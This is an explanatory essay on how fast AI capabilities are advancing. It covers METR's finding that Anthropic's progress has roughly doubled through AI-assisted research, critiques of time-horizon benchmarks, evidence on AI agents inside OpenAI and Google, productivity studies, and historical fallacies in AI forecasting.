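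Outsiders could not easily have seen this speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that the released models alone would be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

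Anthropic's public statements were also more conservative than its private estimates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report that the company wrote in August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference matters because Anthropic treats two years of progress in one year as a warning threshold for tighter security and monitoring. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the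 threshold.

### The dispute over the cause

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year.

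METR reached this figure partly by elimination. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute, the computing power used to train its models, did not start growing faster. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. However, elimination can give the wrong answer if the list of alternatives is incomplete, and most of the supporting evidence is secret.

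Direct evidence of how much AI helps is harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because making individuals faster does not make a company faster by the same factor. A researcher may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

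Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI let staff work four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. METR's figures imply that the use of AI has by itself sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. By Redwood's estimate, Anthropic's staff would then be working nearly four times as fast as they would without AI. After Mythos arrived, Redwood considered a fourfold gain very unlikely and guessed that staff were working about 1.55 times as fast. Anthropic has trained better models since then, which may explain some of the gap. The rest would mean that METR's estimate is too high, Redwood's guess was too low, or its conversion from staff speed to progress is wrong.

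AI has mostly been helping human researchers rather than replacing them. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. METR did see some signs that this kind of work will soon matter more.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement in full. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was planning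 to sell shares to the public later that month (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*) and investors may welcome news of faster progress. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, apart from free use of their models, and Anthropic left METR's main conclusions in place. But even METR says that the evidence it saw allows several interpretations, and that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

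One of METR's own caveats is that AECI, like the public ECI, favours tasks that are easy to check, so progress on vaguer ones may have sped up less or not at all. AECI could also understate progress, since METR found signs that it has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

The ratio of 1.9 could also reflect unusually slow progress earlier rather than unusually fast progress now. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, and the ratio drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. When Mythos first appeared, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic used to lag on the ECI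 and might only be catching up. That would still be real progress for Anthropic, but it would not show that the whole field had doubled its speed. The best public ECI score has risen at roughly the same pace since 2024, which fits this explanation, but the public record excludes the unreleased models and so could miss a recent acceleration.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the gain to greater spending. METR's finding on compute addresses only part of this objection. A company can spend more on experiments, data, salaries and running AI agents while its training compute grows at the usual rate. It can also shift more of its training budget to reinforcement learning. This used to take a small share of the computing power, so companies could expand it very quickly until it took up much of the budget. That would produce a temporary burst of progress without faster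 growth in total training compute. METR saw figures for different parts of training and may have ruled this out, but others can't do so from the published evidence.

Spending and AI assistance also partly overlap. If Anthropic buys more computing power so that Claude can do more research, an economist can correctly attribute the gain to spending, and METR can correctly attribute it to AI. But the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A gain that depends on rising spending will end when the budget stops growing, whereas progress can keep accelerating if each new model gets more research out of the same money. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident in that conclusion.

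## The case that test results run ahead of real work

METR's finding about Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. A third group accepts that AI is improving quickly at such tasks, but thinks its performance in ordinary work and its effect on what people produce are rising much more slowly. Naam belongs to this group, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* sets out a broader version of the view.

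Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to change a great deal, but over decades, because people and organisations take up new technology slowly for reasons that better models don't remove. A hospital, for example, has to check that a system is safe before relying on it, however quickly the next version arrives. They also distrust exams as a guide to professional work, because the questions a model answers to pass the bar exam are not what lawyers do day to day.

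Naam's claim is narrower and easier to test. He looks at AI companies' own researchers, who get the newest models first and know how to use them. Naam thinks AI does far worse in these researchers' work than on tests, which slow adoption alone would not explain. He makes the comparison in minutes and hours of human work, so it depends on how METR arrives at its hours.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

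*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. It combined three sets of software tasks to cover both very weak and very strong models. As Second Thoughts explains, one set has 66 single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds. At the other end, RE-Bench has research problems so hard that experts get eight hours to make progress on them.

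METR first has skilled people attempt the tasks and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Where nobody succeeded, it estimates the length. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and a is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a is 0.6. An 80% chance of success is 1.39 in log-odds, so the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, which makes the model's 80% horizon about 48 minutes. If success fell more slowly with length, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an even shorter 80% horizon.

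METR's task lengths depend heavily on whom it timed, mostly skilled programmers who had never seen the code before. tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, objects that people who know their code well do most software development, so AI has to match them before it can take over their jobs. On tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were roughly ten times as fast as the outsiders, so a "four-hour task" might take the person who normally does it 24 minutes.

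The estimates of human time are also noisy. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the task lengths. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that stretches all the task lengths equally changes the level of the trend line but not its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be too short and the horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they did. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

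Another objection is that the test tasks differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR's own paper acknowledged: a program can score every task, nobody has to coordinate or compete with anyone else, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish a single mistake severely. METR tried to measure the effect of such differences by rating its longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work harder, such as novel situations or real-time coordination, according to a passage quoted in *the length of horizons*. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This suggests that the measured horizons are too long for real work, though the trend may still be about right. However, a program could score even the messiest tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about work that can't be scored automatically.

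### METR's November update

The original task set soon became too easy. METR (2026) enlarged it in January, raising the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on a new set with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's summary that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the original paper's estimate of about seven months for the six years to 2025.

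The week-long horizon is less firmly measured than the minutes and hours in the older set. Paying enough skilled people to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, so the new task lengths are partly estimates. Horizons in this range could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The pace of growth is easier to believe, since it is close to the doubling time of roughly four months that METR and others had already found for the period since 2024.

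Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and said he was not surprised by the results.

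These results fit the view that AI is strong where answers are easy to check, but they don't show that judgement has stopped improving. METR rated the best models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing tests and rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is progress, but its speed is hard to measure, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. If researchers can precisely measure progress only on easily checked tasks, forecasts will tend to rest on those tasks, and forecasters will have to guess separately how fast judgement is improving.

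Some very long tasks also need little judgement. In April, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed programming tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a program of 16,000 lines. Because the original program already existed, nobody had to decide what the new one should do. In human work, longer tasks usually need more judgement, which is why a time horizon of a week sounds impressive, but test designers can create long tasks that need little of it.

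### What AI achieves inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined how the company's own researchers use coding agents. An AI system reviewed the researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months of the data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

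In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined the intern as working under human direction, so the claim is consistent with frequent interventions. Anyone who took the announcement to mean that agents could reliably do several days of research alone would have badly overestimated them.

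OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) update of 18 November changed the method somewhat and gave figures for tasks that agents finished on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The rate for writing the code that runs finished models was 25%. TechRadar also reports that agents sometimes hand back work that looks complete but contains mistakes that take a person a lot of work to correct. Such mistakes take more time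 to deal with than an obvious failure because someone has to find them first.

OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and a tenth of them used more than about $23,000 worth. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people. An agent that fails half the time can be worth this much if a researcher can start several attempts at once and easily discard the bad ones. But these figures are weak evidence of output, because researchers who don't pay for their own agents have little reason to economise, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

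### How well Naam's comparison holds up

Naam estimates from these records that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. From a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, he gets nine minutes. He finds that the 80% horizons each company's model should have on METR's tests are longer by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Naam's figure of 16 minutes is plausible. OpenAI's success rates for October allow a rough check with METR's formula, if we treat each range as a single task length in its middle, about 170 and 339 minutes. The log-odds of success are −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, so a is 0.46. The curve then crosses 50% at about 133 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck, because Naam raised his figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and this calculation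 does not. It also extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. Still, these success rates are hard to reconcile with 80% success on tasks that take anything like a day.

The test side of the ratio is less certain. Naam's ratios imply that he is comparing the 16 minutes with a test horizon of about nine hours, and Google's nine minutes with about six hours. He didn't measure these horizons but estimated them from the models' capability index scores, using a rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon. The longest horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours. If the rule is off by five points for the newest models, the ratio is off by a factor of two.

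Part of the gap may also come from comparing different people. Naam acknowledges that an expert in a field may be ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, dividing by ten reduces his ratios from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. But OpenAI describes the estimates only as the time a human would take, and an AI system made them. If they refer to an ordinary programmer, they need little correction. The remaining gap could therefore be anywhere from about threefold to the full 33 or 41.

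How much a gap of this size matters depends on whether it is growing. If AI's horizon in real work is 33 times shorter than on tests but doubles just as fast, real work is five doublings behind, or about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the gap is only threefold, the delay is about six months. In either case, a forecaster who had confused test tasks with real work would have to make every predicted date later but could keep the rest of the forecast. If the horizon in real work also doubles more slowly, the delay grows every month, and extending the test trend to 2028 gives a badly wrong answer for real work.

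Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon barely moved between June and October. The March figures seem at first to support him. The same rough calculation puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March, so it rose by only about a third over the next seven months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have almost quadrupled it.

The 50% horizon rose much faster than the 80% horizon, from about 51 minutes to 133, a factor of 2.6, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon lagged because the success curve became flatter as AI improved proportionally more on the longer tasks. In March, AI's success rate on the shorter tasks was about 1.8 times its rate on the longer ones, and by October the ratio had fallen to about 1.3.

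One reason for a flatter curve could be that some tasks fail whatever their length. A researcher may give an agent an unclear request, or the agent may need a tool that doesn't work. As models improve, such tasks make up more of the remaining failures, and they hold down the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose that a fixed share of tasks was impossible for these reasons in both months. Removing them from OpenAI's figures gives the following horizons:

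| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon, March to October | 50% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 to 16 minutes | 51 to 133 minutes |
| 10% | 15 to 26 minutes | 60 to 181 minutes |
| 20% | 19 to 44 minutes | 72 to 248 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon more than doubled in seven months, and the 50% horizon grew 3.4-fold, nearly as fast as on METR's tests. Naam says that adjusting for ambiguous tasks doesn't change his conclusions much. That seems right about the length of the horizon, since even 44 minutes is far below nine hours. The claim that real work is improving much more slowly looks weaker, because it depends mainly on the 80% horizon, which is very sensitive to the share of impossible tasks, and nobody knows that share.

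The choice of tasks could also distort the trend. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November figures, reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. People who find that an agent can do easy four-hour jobs start giving it harder ones, which makes progress look slower than it is. But people rarely delegate work they expect an agent to botch. In September's report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI's success rates therefore probably understate how fast agents are improving and overstate how much of a researcher's job they could do.

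Google's chart isn't conclusive because it covers only one period, but it makes a quirk in OpenAI's records a less likely explanation for the low level there.

Naam's figure of a more than 100-fold gap between real work and *AI 2027* deserves less weight. The scenario's forecasts have since been updated. *AI 2027* also took its task lengths from METR's scale and warned that real work might lag well behind. The large gap counts against anyone who treated the scenario's curve as a prediction about everyday research.

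### Why no scale measures how much better AI has become

Naam and people who trust METR's trend disagree about minutes, not about capability itself. The researcher Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure can support the claim that AI became four times as capable in a year, or that progress has gone from steady to explosive, because none of them measures capability in equal units.

The order of test scores is informative, but the distance between them depends on the test. With temperature, by contrast, going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. If Ann gets six questions out of ten right and Ben gets four, Ann is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better. A different set of questions could have given them nine and two with no change in either person's ability.

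The capability index looks more promising because it puts many benchmarks on one scale, but the size of its units depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. Another curve that fits the results equally well would space the same models differently. Even if the curve is right, the index measures how readily models answer benchmark questions, and equal gains on it need not be equal gains in what people care about.

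Lewis objects that doubling a model's time horizon need not double its ability, even though time horizons have real units and two hours is twice as long as one. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one version upgrade would have been a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

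Lewis suggests that the explosive curve may arise because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A person might recall a times table in a second but need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that a doctoral student finishes in an afternoon. An AI system that improved by equal steps would then pass tasks of one hour, two hours, four hours and so on. In METR's data, each extra six percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The same results can be plotted as a fairly straight line or as a curve that shoots upwards, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

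This rules out several familiar arguments. Exponential growth in time horizons doesn't show that AI's underlying ability is growing exponentially, nor does a straight line on the capability index show that it is growing steadily. Naam's ratio of 33 doesn't mean that AI is 33 times worse at real work. Both the capability index and the time horizons show faster progress since 2024, but this might partly reflect a change in the tests. Newer benchmarks concentrate on maths, coding and reasoning, and they separate strong models more sharply than older ones, so the same improvement in a model can produce a larger rise. Lewis regards this explanation as consistent with the data but far from proven.

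His argument still allows many uses of test results. A model that scores higher on many tests is very probably better. A forecast that AI will complete week-long software tasks half the time by a given date is about an event, so one can check it without a scale of capability. Comparing minutes on METR's tests with minutes at OpenAI is also legitimate, as long as it stays a comparison of minutes. But a forecaster cannot extend a curve to some number of hours and assume that human-level AI lies there, because the scale doesn't establish how those hours relate to human-level ability.

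Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure. People pay for labour by the hour, so a system that replaces twice as many hours may be worth about twice as much, whether or not it is twice as intelligent. This moves the argument from test scores to what people produce with AI.

### Studies of what people produce

The best-known experiment of this kind is METR's 2025 study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers brought 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

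The random assignment makes this good evidence about those programmers and tools, but not about AI in general. The programmers used models from early 2025 and had years of experience with their own code, which is where an outside assistant has the least to add. One finding has held up better. The programmers could not tell whether AI was speeding them up, and they overestimated its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

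METR repeated the experiment later that year with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part in the first study now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. A more serious problem was that many programmers disliked working without AI so much that they stayed away or held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it, which probably hides part of the gain. In February 2026, METR announced that it was changing the design. The two experiments suggest that AI tools have become more helpful, though from a low starting point, and the second result is closer to a lower limit on their present effect than an estimate of it.

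Later evidence relies more on self-reports. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that figure, including its own experiment.

Even an accurate report of time saved can mislead, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks, and the change in the value of the work. Suppose AI cuts a job from ten hours to one, but the result is worth only what the worker could have produced in two hours without AI. A worker who would never have done the job without AI can truthfully report a tenfold speed-up, even though AI only doubled the value of that hour's work. This may explain how employees can report enormous speed-ups while their companies' results change far less.

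A project with a measurable result avoids much of this trouble. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one such project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed now takes people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026.

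GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no gains that held up under careful checking, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which AI and people do equally well, with AI the better buy below it. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best model was competitive only up to the cost of about 22 hours of a human expert's work.

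The speedrun is a demanding test because the volunteers had already made the obvious improvements. It is also a single project, METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. But it shows the same pattern as OpenAI's records under quite different conditions. AI makes a useful contribution quickly, then gets less out of additional time and money than people do. The low figures should not be treated as permanent, since the contribution went from zero with the older models to something real with the newer ones within about a year.

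### Why AI research might not have to wait

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI's effects on the whole economy to take time, but a much weaker reason to expect AI research to stay slow. An AI company doesn't have to persuade customers, retrain a whole profession or wait for a regulator before its own staff use a new model. If the model helps them build a better one sooner, the better one can help them build the next, as Rodriguez describes. This loop requires only a few thousand people to change how they work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly through its use of AI, suggests that the loop may already be having some effect.

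According to Infobae, METR thinks the speed-up could grow if AI takes over more research tasks. In that case, AI could become far more capable while most offices still used it to draft emails, and a forecaster could learn little from the slow spread of today's products about when human-level AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy and still underestimate progress in the laboratories.

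Naam's evidence is useful here because it comes from inside a laboratory, where slow adoption can't explain poor performance. Each OpenAI researcher's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Over roughly the same period, since August 2025, progress on OpenAI's internal version of the capability index has been 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index, and better research may take time to show up in a finished model. Even so, agents' working time has increased elevenfold, while models have so far improved at most slightly faster than before.

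Bottlenecks would explain this. OpenAI itself expects the work AI does least well to take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace of research. Suppose AI speeds up half of a project's work tenfold and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast, and any further gains would have to come from the other half.

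At OpenAI, much of that other half is judgement. Staff working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed some of the ideas together with AI, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another said he still believed he was better than AI at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

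## Why new results lead to predictions of human-level AI within a few years

After a striking new result, some people predict that human-level AI is only a few years away. They may be reasoning badly, or they or the reporters who quote them may gain from a bold forecast. Or the result may be good evidence that human-level AI is closer than they had thought. All of this was already happening in July 1958, when the US Navy presented the perceptron, an early neural network.

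### The perceptron announcement

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron, a machine that would learn to tell patterns apart. Its light sensors connect at random to a set of units, and each unit adds its signal to one of two responses, such as "square" and "circle". The machine gives the response with the stronger total signal. During training, the experimenter shows it a shape and forces the correct response, which strengthens the active units that feed that response. A new square tends to activate more of the units strengthened by earlier squares than of those strengthened by circles, so the machine usually classifies it correctly. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 units for each response, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify about 92% of the shapes it had seen and 85% of new ones.

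No such machine existed yet. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), a pilot model was about a year from completion, and Rosenblatt had simulated the design on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. He and the Navy demonstrated the simulation at a press event in Washington. In one experiment, the computer received squares placed at random on the left or right of a field and identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. Rosenblatt said it had learned the difference after 30 to 40 squares. This was an achievement, because nobody had programmed a rule for left and right. But it didn't show that the machine could recognise a square, since any two shapes on the same side activate many of the same sensors.

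*The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second article followed on 13 July, under a headline that Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* gives as "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". In it, Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He thought that hearing speech in one language and instantly translating it into another was only one more step away, though a difficult one.

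It is hard to tell how much of the exaggeration came from the press. The Navy boasted in its newsletter that the system could teach itself, but did not predict there that it would walk or be conscious. Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Yet he had opened his own article that summer by promising a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Later in the article, he admitted that the version he had analysed by late 1957 could not form useful classes by itself. Without an experimenter to force the right responses, it ended up giving the same response to everything.

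Neural networks now recognise faces and translate speech, so Rosenblatt was right about what his idea could lead to, but he underestimated how much work remained.

### Errors of reasoning

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) traces many such mistakes to our habit of seeing someone do one thing and guessing what else they can do. This works well with people. A stranger who gives clear directions can probably also explain how to pay for the bus. Brooks argues that we make the same guess about machines, where it often fails. In 2017, software could correctly label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park", but it could not answer questions that any person who gave that label could answer, such as what shape a Frisbee is or whether a three-month-old could play.

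Today's models can answer those questions, so the example is out of date, as is Brooks's remark that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. But it is still easy to make the mistake of assuming that a model that does one task well can also do the related tasks a person could do. OpenAI's agents, for example, are much better at monitoring a training run than at launching one, a gap that few managers would expect in an employee. It is also a mistake to assume that a model that fails at a simple task will fail at harder ones. A person who can't count the letters in a word is unlikely to be good at advanced maths, but a language model may be.

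The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a different error, the first-step fallacy, and credited the term to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it assume without evidence that an early success is the start of a continuous path to the goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus compares this to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by continuing.

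*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) recounts Bar-Hillel's observation that early progress in machine translation made a complete system seem very close. Researchers had a working electronic dictionary by 1954 and quickly solved many other problems. But these were the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Suppose a project has 100 problems and a team solves 90 of them in the first year. At that pace, the last ten would take about six weeks, but if each is a hundred times as hard as the earlier ones, they will take 11 years. By the mid-1960s, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and Dreyfus judged it the field's clearest failure.

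Dreyfus's own forecast was wrong. He thought that major progress on tasks such as translation would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain, but digital computers now translate well. In 2012, the year deep learning began to transform the field, he still saw no reason to believe that researchers were making progress towards AI. A forecast based on the first-step fallacy has too little support, but it can still come true, because some first steps do lead to the goal.

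In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. One, which she takes from Dreyfus, is the belief that narrow abilities lie on a continuum with general intelligence. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, but commentators hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. Brooks points out that even a small change in the rules would have disrupted its play, while a good human player would have adapted.

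Another reason is the belief that whatever people find hard is hard for machines too. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, the company's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains". Marcus replied that charades was much harder for AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had explained why difficulty for people is a poor guide. Perception and movement evolved over a billion years, so people do these things without noticing how complex they are, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent and takes effort. A forecaster who ranks tasks by how hard people find them will think that a machine that has mastered Go has little left to learn.

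Mitchell also blames what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics in 1976. A programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he needs to prove. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Researchers name benchmarks in the same hopeful way. When AI systems outscored people, typically paid online workers, on tests with names such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, journalists reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only narrow versions of the skills they were named after, and a system could often find the right answer from statistical patterns without reading in the ordinary sense. Careful people make this mistake too, because describing a program as "reading" is a natural but misleading analogy. Mitchell regards analogy as central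 to intelligence, according to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke.

The last fallacy she describes is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and so doesn't need a body. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from text alone, and those who called it a step towards general intelligence assumed that this kind of learning could be enough. Later events support her less on this fallacy than on the other three. Models without bodies have since become far better than GPT-3 at maths and programming, so those skills can't require a body, though others, such as handling objects, still may.

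Brooks, Dreyfus and Mitchell quote researchers, companies and journalists to support their accounts. The quotations show that people have described AI in misleading ways, but not how often such descriptions led to a forecast. Someone may call a result a first step out of habit but have better reasons for expecting human-level AI soon.

### Incentives and selection

Brooks admits that he once made an overconfident extrapolation himself while raising money. When he ran a large laboratory at MIT, he showed sponsors that the storage on a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have produced about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. The doubling had stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music collection. The trend was real and sponsors had good reason to find it exciting, so Brooks had little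 incentive to discuss how it might end.

A laboratory can attract money and staff more easily if people believe its goal is near. Marshall Yovits, who oversaw the perceptron's funding at the Office of Naval Research, later told an interviewer that a government agency had to publicise good work to keep public support. Rosenblatt's laboratory welcomed the attention too. These incentives can distort forecasts even if nobody lies, because a researcher who thinks human-level AI could take anywhere from five to 50 years can mention only the shortest estimate.

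*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reviews sociological research on how such promises shape science. A promise attracts money and people, which then put researchers under pressure to deliver, and rival groups make their own promises to avoid losing support. A forecast can therefore help bring about the progress it predicts. Most of the evidence comes from case studies in fields such as biotechnology, which show how this can happen but not how often. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance that drew heavily on interviews, found that the people closest to the technical work were often less certain about it than the managers and users who relied on it. If AI is similar, the most confident forecasts may come from people who manage or use the research rather than do it.

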